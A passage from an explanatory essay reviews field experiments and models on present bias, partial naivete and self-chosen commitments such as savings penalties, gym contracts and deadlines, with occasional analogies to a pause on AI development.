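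Among students who had put off work in the first week, seeing the summary reduced further delay, as the optimism explanation predicts, and made them more willing to commit themselves, as the naivete explanation predicts. Breig and colleagues compared each student who had moved tasks and then seen the summary with a similar student who hadn't seen it. They classified 39% as too optimistic about time, 25% as present-biased, 21% as both and 15% as neither.

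These percentages are imprecise because they depend on a few dozen students at most. Only about 15% of the sample put off work in the first week, and just as many brought work forward, so average delay was close to zero. The experiment is good evidence that optimism about time explains some delay, but it doesn't show how much of the overprediction in gyms comes from that optimism.

Present bias and optimism call for different remedies. A penalty can hold a present-biased person to a plan that she still thinks, on reflection, is right. But it might punish an optimist for responding sensibly to a busier week than she expected, and a record of how her earlier plans turned out would probably help her more.

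### Does experience correct the mistake?

The students' forecasts in Acland and Levy's study became more accurate during the term, but this may have had little to do with self-knowledge. Both groups lowered their forecasts by the second session, and the drop remained in comparisons of predictions made equally far ahead. Acland and Levy suspect that students start the autumn with unrealistic ideas about their free time. Even the later forecasts in the group without the $100 offer were four times actual attendance in weeks without a coupon.

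*Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) gives a condition under which people learn about their self-control problems over time. Acland and Levy point out that their participants had limited opportunities to learn this. A student without a gym membership has in effect committed herself not to go, so she never sees how often she would have failed to use a membership. A tight commitment can also stall learning. If a bank locks up someone's savings, she doesn't find out whether she would have left them alone.

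Payday borrowers, who take out small, expensive loans to last until their next wages arrive, get many more chances to learn. Allcott, Kim, Taubinsky and Zinman (2022), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, found that borrowers on average predicted fairly accurately how likely they were to borrow again, though less experienced borrowers were more likely to underestimate it. People may therefore learn a good deal from frequent and obvious failures. But, as John suggested about savers, people who know they will fail unaided can still misjudge how strong a restraint they need.

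People also have to act on what they learn. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's gym data, annual memberships ended automatically after twelve months, and members who seldom went tended to let them lapse. Those who stayed for a second year averaged 5.98 visits a month, compared with 4.36 for the original group in its first year, although only 35 people in this comparison stayed. Monthly members could learn just as much from their attendance, but they had to cancel to leave. Their average attendance fell after the first six months, even though those who rarely went had the most reason to cancel.

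### The range of estimates

Few researchers have estimated β̂ directly. Besides the studies above, Skiba and Tobacman (2008), in *Payday Loans, Uncertainty and Discounting*, estimated a β of 0.53 and a β̂ of 0.9 for a sample of payday borrowers, according to Acland and Levy. The last column of the table gives the results on a common scale, converted with the earlier formula where necessary.

| Setting | β | β̂ | Share of own bias foreseen |
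|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription tasks | 0.83 | 0.96 or more | 24% at most |
| Gym visits | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.9 | 33% |
| Payday loans (2008 estimate) | 0.53 | 0.9 | 21% |
| Characters on a screen | – | – | almost none |

All of these shares are below the 46% of her bias that John's saver, with β = 0.6, would need to foresee before she set any penalty. In that example, people with average foresight would therefore choose no commitment, and those who chose weak commitments would understand themselves better than average. But the threshold depends on the plan. If saving unaided required a β of at least 0.95, the same saver would set a penalty after foreseeing just 12.5% of her bias, though the penalty would be too small.

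Averages also hide large differences between people. *Sophistication about Self-Control* (Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues, 2021) compared ideal, predicted and actual body weight in a representative German survey. About a third of people behaved consistently, and 57% of the rest were at least partly aware of their self-control problems. The 57% counts people who foresee at least some of their bias, not how much of it they foresee, so it doesn't contradict the low figures in the table. People who were aware of their problems were more likely to use commitment devices such as retirement savings plans.

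Some of the variation comes from differences in method. Augenblick and Rabin compared predictions of work with later choices, while Acland and Levy had to infer part of their answer from the cash value of coupons. The payday loan estimate comes with an annual δ of only 0.45, so borrowers would value a benefit a year away at less than half its worth even before β is applied. Acland and Levy take this to mean that either the borrowers were unusual or the model of their borrowing was incomplete.

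The circumstances in which people choose can also distort the measurement. In an experiment with real work, Zhang (2021, *Times Are Changing*) randomly varied the state people were in when they chose and kept the delays the same. The time preference inferred from their choices differed by up to 44% depending on that state. An error like this in β has a large effect on the estimated share of bias foreseen, because the formula divides by 1 − β. With a β̂ of 0.96, a person foresees about 24% of her bias if her β is 0.83, but 40% if it is 0.9.

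## Are the penalties and deadlines people set for themselves strong enough?

John's model predicts that partially naive savers who sign a contract will set penalties too small to make them keep it. Economists can test this by offering people a real commitment, letting them set some of the terms, and observing what they do. If savers and patients with their own money at stake choose terms too weak to bind them, it is more plausible that policymakers would do the same with a pause.

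The trials report take-up, the share of people offered the commitment who accept it, and follow-through, the share of those accepting who then do what it required. Low follow-through fits John's prediction, but a broken commitment wasn't always too weak, because people also fail when they fall ill, change their minds, or knowingly take on something difficult.

### Savers who chose their own penalty

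John ran the Philippine trial with a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao. Interviewers went door to door near two of the bank's branches and recruited 913 people who had a large expense coming up, such as school fees or house repairs. Of these, 94% were women. About a week later, a marketer visited and helped them draw up a savings plan with a goal, a date three to six months away, and equal instalments. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household earned in a week, and the median weekly instalment was 150 pesos.

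Half the sample, chosen at random, was then offered an account that made the plan binding. If a client fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account and gave her penalty to charity. She set the penalty when she signed, but it had to be at least 150 pesos for goals below 2,500 pesos and at least 250 pesos for larger goals. Another quarter was offered an account that restricted withdrawals but required no further deposits, and the remaining quarter was offered neither account.

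The marketers reached 423 people with the instalment offer, and 114 of them (27%) opened an account. About 80% of these clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. Fifty-one completed their plans. The other 63 (55%) defaulted and paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. Of those who defaulted, 35 made no deposit after the opening one, and only ten made more than five instalments before they stopped.

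These figures leave out some people who dropped out even sooner. Marketers collected the opening deposit a week after clients signed, and 45 of the 159 who signed never paid it. John counts them as having declined. Counting them as having accepted raises take-up to 38% and lowers follow-through from 45% to 32%.

By their goal dates, people offered the instalment account had still saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, which had saved an average of just 27. The 429 is net of penalties and includes everyone who turned the account down. The clients who finished had reached goals of between 950 and 7,150 pesos, while 31 of the 63 defaulters lost everything they had put into the account. Judged only by average savings, the account would look like a success, even though most of its clients paid a penalty.

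### Bad luck or a weak penalty?

A saver who defaults because her child falls ill hasn't made a mistake. To see how common such emergencies were, John surveyed people afterwards about 17 kinds, including illness, job loss and flood damage. Forty-five per cent had had at least one in the previous six months, and the weekly rate of emergencies was about 2.8%.

At that rate, roughly 37% of clients would have had an emergency during a typical 16-week plan. If every emergency forced a default, bad luck could explain about two-thirds of the defaults, so the number of defaults is not strong evidence against bad luck. Their timing is much better evidence, because emergencies arriving at a steady rate would end about 3% of plans each week, but 31% of clients stopped right after their opening deposit. A tropical storm struck the region that December, but 41 accounts had already defaulted by then.

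Differences in luck don't seem to explain why so many people defaulted immediately. The people with the most emergencies would default first, but for this many to do so immediately, a large part of the group would have needed well over 0.31 emergencies a week, and the highest rate anyone reported was 0.19. People who expected frequent emergencies also had good reason to avoid the contract, but John found no sign that people who had more emergencies in the previous year avoided it.

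Other surprises may also have led clients to default. Those with little say over the household budget were more likely to default but no less likely to sign, so some probably ran into resistance at home that they hadn't expected. That is an error of foresight, but it isn't a mistake about present bias. John points out that a small unforeseen cost can make even a fully sophisticated saver default, because she has chosen a penalty only just large enough to keep her saving. The data give less support to two other surprises. People who lived further from the bank didn't default more often, and defaulters had overestimated their future income no more than clients who finished.

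John looked for partial naivete directly by measuring who was present-biased and how much temptation they expected. The baseline survey asked people to choose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. John classed 17% as present-biased because they demanded more to wait a month starting now than to wait a month starting later. To measure expected temptation, John asked people to imagine ten vouchers for restaurant meals, valid for two years, and compared how many they would ideally use in the first year with how many they would be tempted to use. Among present-biased people, those who reported more temptation were less likely to sign, and less likely to sign and then default. When they did sign, they chose larger penalties.

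The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern depends on very few people, since only about 14 of the defaulters counted as present-biased. When John looked only at clients who had signed, the link between this measure of self-awareness and default was no longer statistically significant. So the trial gives good evidence that bad luck didn't cause the early defaults, and weaker evidence that clients defaulted because they had underestimated their bias.

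### Why did so many choose the minimum?

The savers who chose the minimum may have thought a small penalty would be enough. But they may also have taken the bank's figure as the normal or recommended amount. This would be an example of anchoring, the tendency of people's answers to shift towards a number they happen to have heard. John didn't test how clients would have responded to a different minimum, so it's unclear how many would have chosen 150 pesos on their own.

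The rules of the account also gave clients a reason not to choose a larger penalty. The bank took the penalty out of money the client had already deposited, and the opening deposit could be as small as the minimum penalty. If a client had promised 500 pesos and then quit with 150 in the account, the bank could have collected only 150. A larger penalty would therefore have done little to make her return with a second deposit, which is when most defaulters gave up. To bind herself more tightly from the start, she would have had to make a larger opening deposit.

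Other clients may have wanted a penalty smaller than 150 pesos. If so, the minimum penalty was larger than they thought they needed, and it still wasn't enough for many of them.

*Self-control and demand for preventive health* (Bai, Handel and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in India in which one group of patients could add any stake, from zero up, to a contract for visits to a doctor. More than 80% of the contracts had a stake of zero. This makes it less likely that John's savers would have chosen substantial penalties if the bank hadn't mentioned 150 pesos, although zero could be an anchor too. People clustered at the minimum in both trials, whether it was most of a day's wage or nothing, so the amount they chose is a poor measure of how much restraint they thought they needed.

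### Paying in advance for the doctor

Bai and colleagues worked with a private health provider in four villages in Punjab. They recruited 1,725 people who had high blood pressure or were at high risk of it. People in this group should see a doctor every two months. The provider held a weekly clinic in each village, where a consultation cost 30 rupees, about an hour's pay at the minimum farm wage.

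Some participants could sign a fixed contract for three visits in six months. They paid 135 rupees up front and got 15 back at each visit. Others could sign the personalised version, in which they paid 90 rupees for the three consultations plus whatever stake they chose, and got the stake back in equal parts as they attended. A control group could pay at each visit. Half of each group, again chosen at random, also got a 50% discount on consultations.

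The contract binds a patient less strongly than the sum she pays suggests, because she never gets most of it back, even if she attends. On the day of the clinic, a patient with a fixed contract can have a consultation she has already paid for and collect 15 rupees, while a patient without a contract would have to pay 30. A fixed contract therefore makes attending 45 rupees cheaper that day, and a personalised contract with no extra stake makes it 30 rupees cheaper.

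At full price, about 14% of people took up each contract. With the discount, take-up rose to 26% for the fixed contract and 39% for the personalised one. But between 62% and 77% of the people who signed, depending on the contract, never made a visit. At full price, 9.5% of people offered the fixed contract and 9.9% of those offered the personalised one went at least once, compared with 8.9% of the control group. Bai and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these rates and no improvement in blood pressure.

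The contracts achieved less than even the modest follow-through suggests. About 14% of the fixed-contract group signed at full price, and 8% of the group signed but never saw the doctor, so nearly 6% signed and went at least once. But attendance in the whole group was only 0.6 percentage points higher than in the control group. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, most of the signers who saw the doctor would probably have gone anyway.

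The trial randomly offered people either a fixed contract or one they could design themselves. The fixed contract staked 15 rupees more on each visit than most people chose for themselves. It attracted as many people but didn't raise attendance. Either the extra 15 rupees was too little to matter, or the size of the stake wasn't the main obstacle.

Bai and colleagues also considered other obstacles. Forgetfulness doesn't seem to have been important, because a reminder two weeks before the contracts ended had no effect. Confusion about the terms doesn't seem to have been either, since people who struggled with the comprehension questions were no more likely to fail. About two-thirds of participants lived within a kilometre of the clinic. However, 12% of those who signed mentioned persuasion or social pressure as a reason, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the offer may have briefly made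 high blood pressure seem urgent. A patient whose concern faded may have stopped wanting what she signed up for, rather than misjudged her self-control, and a stronger penalty would have punished her for changing her mind.

Bai and colleagues favor partial naivete as the explanation. They fitted a model of present bias to people's choices and estimated an average β of 0.365 and an average β̂ of 0.795, which means that people foresaw about a third of their bias. That share is close to Acland and Levy's estimate for gym visits, but it deserves less confidence. The model leaves out social pressure and fading concern, so it overstates how many missed visits were due to present bias, and they concede that their β is arguably too low. The fitted model also implies that about 40% of participants gave the future no weight when deciding whether to go. Using these estimates, Bai and colleagues calculate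 that asking people for slightly more money in advance would have left them even worse off.

### Locked savings, cigarettes and gym visits

People can also fail under a strict commitment if it restricts the wrong thing. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of another bank in Mindanao an account that locked withdrawals. Each client chose whether the lock would open on a certain date or when her savings reached a certain amount. 28% of the clients (202) accepted. A year later, about half of those who accepted had deposited nothing beyond the opening 100 pesos, and only six of the 62 who had set a target amount had reached it.

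The lock stopped clients from withdrawing money but did little to make them deposit more. A pause rule could have a similar gap if it stopped a developer from releasing new models but not from training them. For clients with a target amount, the lock carried a penalty of sorts, since the bank held their money until they reached the target. But that penalty was smallest at the start, when they had only 100 pesos in the account. The targets also had no deadline, so the 56 clients who hadn't reached theirs after a year could still do so later.

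As in John's trial, savings rose on average. People who got the offer ended the year with 411 pesos more at the bank than the control group, although the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level. John's withdrawal account, which had the same terms as this one, produced nearly the same monthly gain, and 79% of its clients made no deposit after the first.

Ashraf and colleagues also offered two optional extras. One was a locked box for small change, and 167 of the 202 clients took it. Only the bank had the key, but the box was easy to break open. The other was an automatic transfer from the client's main account into the savings account, which only two clients wanted. Many clients said they didn't use their main account often enough for automatic transfers to be useful, so the difference may not show a preference for the weaker restraint.

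Two further trials, which John summarises, let people stake money on their own health. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, published in 2010, Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Of those, 34% passed the test, and the rest lost an average of 277 pesos.

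This follow-through is about as low as for the doctor's visits in Punjab, but the contract was much more effective. It raised the share of smokers who quit by three percentage points among everyone offered it, including the large majority who declined. Only about 3.7% of that group signed and passed, so most of those who passed would probably have kept smoking without the contract. John adds that people who fail a test like this may still have cut down.

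The two-thirds who failed evidently needed something stronger than the stake they had, but that doesn't show they misjudged themselves. A smoker who knew she had only a one-in-three chance of quitting might still reasonably risk 277 pesos on it. Researchers can't tell naive signers from those taking a sensible gamble without knowing what they expected when they signed.

Follow-through was higher in a 2015 trial by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*. Workers at a large American company could stake their own money on a pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym. John reports that 12% made the pledge, staking $58 on average, and that 63% of them kept it. The easy target of one visit a fortnight probably helped.

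### Deadlines

People can also bind themselves with deadlines. Ariely and Wertenbroch tested this in two studies, published in 2002 as *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*. In one, executive MBA students could set their own essay deadlines and lost 1% of the grade for each day they were late. John reports that 68% of students set deadlines, while Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, report that 73% set one for at least one essay. According to John, every essay came in on time. In the other study, people did paid proofreading and lost $1 for each day they were late. Everyone given the choice set at least one deadline, but John reports that participants were about eight days late in total over three papers.

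Ariely and Wertenbroch found that people did worst when they had no deadlines before the final one. Those who set their own did better, especially if they spaced them fairly evenly. But Bisin and Hyndman reanalysed the original data and found that the improvement was statistically significant only for the students' final grades, which also depended on other work, and not for the essays themselves. In the proofreading study people did perform better with deadlines, though they enjoyed the task less.

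Bisin and Hyndman ran two experiments in which students in New York put lists of 150 or 200 words into alphabetical order. A list usually took less than an hour. In one experiment students had a week to do a single list for $20, and in the other they had two weeks to do up to three lists for $15 each. Some students could set themselves earlier deadlines, and if they missed one they could no longer earn the money for that list.

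With a single list, 31% of the students who were allowed to set themselves deadlines did so. Of all the students allowed to set deadlines, 57.1% finished, compared with 45.6% of those who weren't, but this difference could be due to chance. With three lists, about half the students allowed to set deadlines set at least one. Students with this option completed 36.8% of the lists, compared with 47.0% for students without it. This difference was statistically significant, so being free to set deadlines seems to have lowered completion.

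Some of the deadlines for the single list were certainly weak. Students who set one made it an average of 1.6 days earlier, and many made it less than 12 hours earlier. With three lists, the deadlines may have been too strict. In one session, students who set a deadline for their first list made it an average of 7.7 days earlier, out of a possible 14. Students often began shortly before a deadline, made mistakes, and ran out of time to correct them. An even earlier deadline would have given them less time. Those who started a few hours before a deadline finished in less than half of cases, while those who started a week or more before it finished in at least 70%. Among students who gave up on the first list, 92% never attempted the second.

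Bisin and Hyndman argue that students facing several tasks underestimated their self-control and so set deadlines they didn't need. They call this partial naivete, but in terms of β̂ it is the opposite error, because the students' β̂ was below their β.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They used survey answers to predict which students would set a deadline, and labelled the likely ones present-biased. Among students who had three lists but no chance to set their own deadlines, those labelled present-biased finished as early as the others. The argument works only if a tendency to set deadlines is a good sign of present bias. But the students who set deadlines also had more assignments, belonged to more clubs and spent more time socialising, so they may have set them partly because they were busy.

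Bisin and Hyndman also asked students for their expectations at the start, which helps to show whether those who failed had misjudged their chances or knowingly taken a risk. In the three-list experiment, students put their chance of finishing all three at between 83% and 90% on average, but even without deadlines they completed fewer than half the lists. They were clearly too optimistic, though not necessarily about their present bias. Students often gave up after a failed attempt, and those classified as present-biased were no more likely to do so than the rest. Many students seem to have underestimated how easily they would make mistakes and how soon they would become discouraged.

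### Would larger penalties have worked?

When economists call a commitment too weak, they imply that people would have kept a stronger one. A 2015 study by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, *Self-Control at Work*, seems to support this. Data-entry workers could choose a contract that halved their earnings for the day if they missed an output target they had set themselves. Take-up was 36%, and John reports that workers met their targets 97.4% of the time. John attributes this to the large stakes, which workers didn't choose, and the cautious targets they set.

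These workers couldn't adjust the size of the penalty, so one who underestimated her bias still stood to lose half a day's pay. That probably left a margin for error, and her modest target added to it. But because the contract combined both features, it's hard to say how much each contributed. Some workers would have reached an easy target even without a penalty.

Large stakes can fail when the target is hard. *Betting on Weight Loss and Losing* (Burger and Lynham, 2010) studied people who had placed commercial bets on their own weight loss. John reports that the average stake was $143 and that only 20% won.

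The table compares these commitments. For the five studies by Giné, Royer, Kaur, Burger and Ariely and their co-authors, it uses John's figures.

| Study | Commitment | Take-up | Follow-through | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Regular savings instalments | 27% | 45% completed the plan | 150–300 pesos |
| John | Lock on withdrawals | 42% | 21% made a further deposit | Savings frozen until the goal |
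| Ashraf and colleagues | Lock on withdrawals | 28% | About 50% made a further deposit | Savings frozen until the goal |
| Giné and colleagues | Quitting smoking | 11% | 34% passed the test | Savings lost, 277 pesos on average |
| Royer and colleagues | A gym visit every 14 days | 12% | 63% kept the pledge | $58 on average |
| Bai and colleagues | Three visits to a doctor | 14% (26–39% with discount) | 23–38% made at least one visit | 90–135 rupees at full price |
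| Kaur and colleagues | Daily work target | 36% | 97% met the target | Half the day's earnings |
| Burger and Lynham | Losing weight | Everyone studied had placed a bet | 20% won | $143 on average |
| Ariely and Wertenbroch, essays | Own deadlines | 68% | 100% on time | 1% of the grade per day |
| Bisin and Hyndman, one list | Own deadline | 31% | 55% of those who set one finished | $20 |
| Bisin and Hyndman, three lists | Own deadlines | About half | 33% of lists, for those who set one | $15 per list |

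In these studies, larger penalties didn't always go with more follow-through. The students met every essay deadline with little at stake, while most of the dieters lost substantial bets. But the tasks were so different that we can't infer from this how a larger penalty would affect a given person.

A comparison within John's trial is more useful, because the trial randomized which account people were offered. Offering instalments with a penalty raised average savings by 429 pesos, while offering a lock on withdrawals raised them by 148, although more people accepted the lock. So the account that pressured people to keep depositing raised savings more on average, even though most of its clients broke the contract. But the two accounts differ in more than their strength, and regular instalments might help people save even without a penalty.

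A failure counts as a case of weak commitment only if the person had some control over the terms, still wanted the goal when she gave up, and had no unforeseen good reason to quit. A stronger commitment must also have been able to keep her from quitting. By this standard, many of the failures in the table are doubtful cases. Patients in Punjab may have lost interest, and smokers may have known their chances of quitting. The clients with locked savings stood to lose little or nothing if they stopped making deposits, and the students with three lists might have done better with looser deadlines.

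The closest match is the group of John's savers who quit immediately after opening their accounts. They had set the terms about a week before, and emergencies were too rare to explain why so many quit so soon. We don't know whether a larger penalty would have kept them going, because John didn't assign penalties of different sizes at random. But many defaulters seem to have regretted signing. When the bank later offered clients the account again, 71% of the defaulters declined, compared with 35% of those who had completed their plans. Defaulters who had only been unlucky would have had little reason to turn down the same contract.

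## Is naivete the reason so few people bind themselves?

Most of John's defaulters turned down a second contract, but most people turn down even a first one when it puts their own money at stake. *Who chooses commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) lists 33 studies of take-up. Where people had to stake their own money on a penalty, average take-up was 22%. Commitments seem to be rarer still outside experiments. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015), Laibson points out that very few have appeared in the marketplace without help from behavioural economists or their students. His example is stickK, a commitment-contract business that Ian Ayres and Dean Karlan founded with an MBA student they had recruited.

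Naivete would explain why so few people bind themselves, since many foresee very little of their present bias. But this explanation assumes that people who fully understood their bias would commit themselves. Often they would be right not to, because a commitment takes away the freedom to respond to events, and they may value that freedom more than the restraint.

### What flexibility is worth

Laibson tests this with a model of a person who has one chore to do, such as joining a retirement plan. The chore takes about an hour and costs her $20 on average, but the cost varies from day to day, depending on what else she could do with the time. She learns each day's cost before deciding whether to act, and she loses $5 every day she leaves the chore undone. Before the first day, she can bind herself to do the chore on that day, whatever it costs. She can't make an exception for busy days, because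 nobody else can check how busy she is.

If she has β = 0.7 and knows it, and the cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, Laibson's equations give these averages.

| | Cost of the chore | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She commits to the first day | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |
| She doesn't commit | $7.34 | $8.63 | $15.97 |
| She doesn't commit and has no present bias | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

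If she stays free, she waits for a day when the chore costs less than $14.68. Without present bias she would do it on any day when it cost less than $20, so she waits too long. But the extra waiting costs her only 97 cents on average, while the commitment would cost her $4.03, because she might have to do the chore on a terrible day. She is therefore right to decline the commitment, even though she has a self-control problem and knows exactly how bad it is.

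Commitment becomes worthwhile when the cost is predictable enough. With a daily loss of $5, she commits if the cost never differs from its average by more than $12.50, and otherwise prefers to stay flexible.

Partial naivete narrows this range. A person with β̂ = 0.85 commits only if the largest possible deviation from $20 is between $1.25 and $8.75. Above $8.75 she prefers flexibility, and below $1.25 she expects to do the chore at once even without committing. Suppose the cost varies between $10 and $30. A sophisticated person commits and pays $20 on average, because she correctly predicts paying $21.18 without commitment. The partially naive person predicts paying only $19.62 without commitment, so she doesn't commit and ends up paying $22.44. Here naivete is the reason she doesn't bind herself, and it costs her $2.44.

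A modest price for committing has a larger effect than either of these. Laibson assumes that setting up a contract costs about $5, counting the hassle and any fee. At that price, with a daily loss of $5, nobody with β = 0.7 would sign, however predictable the chore. Even if the chore cost almost exactly $20 every day, a sophisticated person would gain only $3.57 by committing. Apart from some extreme cases, people commit at a $5 price only if the daily loss is below $3.57 and the chore's cost stays within $2.50 of its average. With β̂ = 0.85, a price of $3.53 is enough to rule out commitment in all but the extreme cases.

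Laibson calls commitment a "hothouse flower" that grows only in special conditions, and he thinks naivete only partly explains why it is so rare. He expects people to accept commitments that are free or nearly so. Consistent with this, Carrera and colleagues report that 59% of participants in Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's experiment on tedious work accepted a free commitment, and that demand fell substantially when it had a small price.

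These figures describe one chore with one pattern of costs. Laibson doesn't say how often real situations favour commitment, and he could have chosen numbers that made commitment look better. But his example is enough to show that a low take-up rate alone isn't evidence of naivete.

### When an earlier deadline can't help

In some circumstances, a present-biased person should never want an earlier deadline, even a free one. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove this for anyone with β-δ preferences, whatever her β̂. They assume that the payoff from doing the task varies randomly, with the same odds every day, and that one day's payoff reveals nothing about the next. They also assume that waiting itself carries no penalty, although missing the final deadline may.

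For example, she might choose between a nine-day and a ten-day deadline for an unpleasant task. If she does nothing on the first of the ten days, she faces exactly the nine-day problem the next morning. The longer deadline gives her the same prospects a day later, and she doesn't mind postponing something unpleasant. It also gives her an extra chance to do the task on a day when it is less unpleasant. She will probably procrastinate under either deadline, and the shorter one doesn't reduce her procrastination in a way she values.

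This conclusion can fail when costs change predictably. Heidhues and Strack give the example of a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 and a compulsory task that costs 0.9 today and 1 tomorrow. She puts it off, because tomorrow's cost feels like 0.5 today. If she could also do it on a third day, at a cost of 1.5, she would put it off again tomorrow, because 1.5 discounted by half is 0.75, which is less than 1. Today the third day's cost also feels like 0.75, which is worse than 0.5, so she would pay for a deadline that ruled out the third day.

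The theorem doesn't contradict Laibson's finding that people sometimes commit, because in his model each day's delay adds another $5 to the bill. Heidhues and Strack use it to argue that students in the deadline studies who set themselves early deadlines must either expect their circumstances to change or have preferences that the β-δ formula doesn't describe. A student who sets none may be fully aware of her present bias. A pause on AI is unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions, since the danger from delaying it and the losses from stopping development would probably both change from year to year.

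Some people who seem to need a deadline may not have present bias at all. Heidhues and Strack imagine two people who each have ten days to pay a parking fine before it costs them another $5. One has present bias (β = 0.7) and the other has none, but the hassle of paying varies differently for each. Both often pay on the last day, and on any given day their chances of paying differ by less than one percentage point. An economist who saw only the payment dates could hardly tell them apart. The person without present bias is waiting for a convenient time to pay, and a commitment would only make that harder.

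### Contracts to exercise less

If sensible people often have reason not to bind themselves, it is odd that so many do when researchers offer them the chance. Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to test whether accepting such an offer shows self-knowledge. They asked each member to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment has no financial advantage, so the usual interpretation is that anyone who prefers it knows she needs an incentive to go.

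They also offered her the opposite choice, between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if she went 11 times or fewer. Most of the members faced similar choices with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

| Threshold | Accepted the contract for more visits | Accepted the contract for fewer visits | Accepted the second, among those who accepted the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
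| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A member might want to commit to exercising more, or conceivably less, but it makes no sense for her to risk $80 on both contracts at the same threshold. Yet nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the one for fewer visits, and members who accepted either were more likely to accept the other.

Carrera and colleagues looked for harmless explanations for why members accepted contracts for fewer visits. Members who expected to exceed the 11-visit limit by two or four visits were nearly as likely to accept that contract as those who would give up nothing by accepting it, such as someone who never goes more than five times a month. Members also don't seem to have confused the two offers, because those who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to meet the higher target and less likely to stay under the limit.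 Excluding members who failed a check on attention or understanding reduced acceptance of the contracts for fewer visits only from 31% to 30%.

They favour the explanation that people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth, and that some like to say yes or assume the researchers must be offering something good. Even random mistakes can greatly inflate take-up. If 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% will accept it, because far more people can say yes by mistake than no.

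*Conquering the inner couch potato* gives another reason to doubt that people who bind themselves expect to give in to temptation. Participants in its experiments could commit in advance to a larger reward that took effort or waiting. They rarely abandoned that reward when they could, and they committed more often when it was worth more relative to the easy alternative. They may have ruled out the alternative to make the larger reward more appealing, rather than because they expected their willpower to fail.

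### What happened when members learned about themselves

Carrera and colleagues also gave randomly chosen members information about their own optimism. At first this was only a graph of each member's visits over the previous 20 weeks, which had no effect. In later rounds the researchers also asked members to estimate their average attendance from the graph, and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their visits by about one a week. This fuller version lowered members' forecasts. It also lowered take-up of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points, from 52% among members who received no information. If people decline commitments because they are naive, take-up should have risen.

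The same information made members value a different kind of help more highly. Carrera and colleagues asked how much they would pay for an incentive of between $1 and $12 per visit. Suppose a member expects to go ten times, and the incentive rises by $1 per visit. If she trusts herself to go as often as she should, the increase is worth roughly $10 to her. If she would pay $12, the extra $2 is what she would pay to be pushed into going more often. For each $1 increase, members who received no information would pay an average of 66 cents for this push, and the fuller information raised that amount by $1.36.

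A member who learns that she is likely to miss her target has more reason to want an incentive to visit, but also more reason to fear losing the $80 under the contract. Of the members who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it, 35% missed the target. A payment for each visit gives her an incentive without penalizing her for bad weeks.

A simplified version of an example from Carrera and colleagues shows how expected penalties can outweigh the benefit of a commitment. Suppose a gym visit is worth $8 to someone, and the effort of going is equally likely to cost her anything from $0 to $10. With β̂ = 0.8, she expects to go only when the effort costs less than $6.40. With a $2 penalty for staying at home, she expects to go whenever it costs less than $8, which is what she wants. The extra visits are worth an average of about 13 cents a day to her. But she would also pay the penalty on the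 fifth of days when going isn't worth the effort, an average of 40 cents a day, so she declines the commitment.

Now suppose she discovers that her bias is worse than she thought, and her β̂ falls to 0.6. She now expects to go only when the effort costs less than $4.80 without the penalty, or less than $6 with it. The extra visits the penalty produces are more valuable than before, worth about 31 cents a day, but she expects to pay the penalty on 40% of days, at an average cost of 80 cents a day. Her expected loss from signing rises from 27 to 49 cents a day. John's sophisticated saver with a severe bias declined for much the same reason.

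### How much bias did the gym members foresee?

Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84 from members' forecasts, their later visits and the value they put on incentives. Members therefore foresaw 36% of their bias, close to the one-third that Acland and Levy found among gym-goers in Berkeley. Without incentives, members predicted they would make 11.5 visits over the four weeks but made 7.2.

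The effect of the information is better evidence of naivete about present bias than a gap between forecasts and visits alone, because it helps to separate naivete from optimism about free time. Members who received no information had an estimated β of 0.54 and a β̂ of 0.86, so they foresaw 30% of their bias. Those who received the fuller version had the same β but a β̂ of 0.78, so they foresaw 49%. Carrera and colleagues argue that if members had only underestimated how busy they would be, the information wouldn't have made them value a push more highly.

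They also list estimates of both parameters from other studies. On the same scale, the payday borrowers studied by Allcott and co-authors foresaw 88% of their bias. The figure was 45% for the smokers Chaloupka and co-authors studied, and 39% for the households Mahajan and co-authors studied, which were buying insecticide-treated nets.

Members who accepted the 12-visit contract had an estimated β of 0.50 and a β̂ of 0.81, close to the averages for everyone. If take-up reflected self-knowledge, their beliefs about themselves should have been noticeably different from other members'. Members who were more overoptimistic about their attendance were slightly more likely to accept.

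Carrera and colleagues also estimate that the average person who accepted the 12-visit contract was $18.69 worse off, even after counting the benefits of extra exercise. The contract did increase visits over the four weeks, by about three and a half for members who wanted it and about four for members who hadn't wanted it but received it anyway. A contract can therefore work well on people who didn't ask for it.

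These results weaken some of the evidence for partial naivete from the commitment trials. Signers who fail may have chosen too weak a penalty because they underestimated their bias, but some may have signed out of politeness or confusion and never much wanted the contract. The second explanation could even apply to some of John's savers who quit right after their opening deposit.

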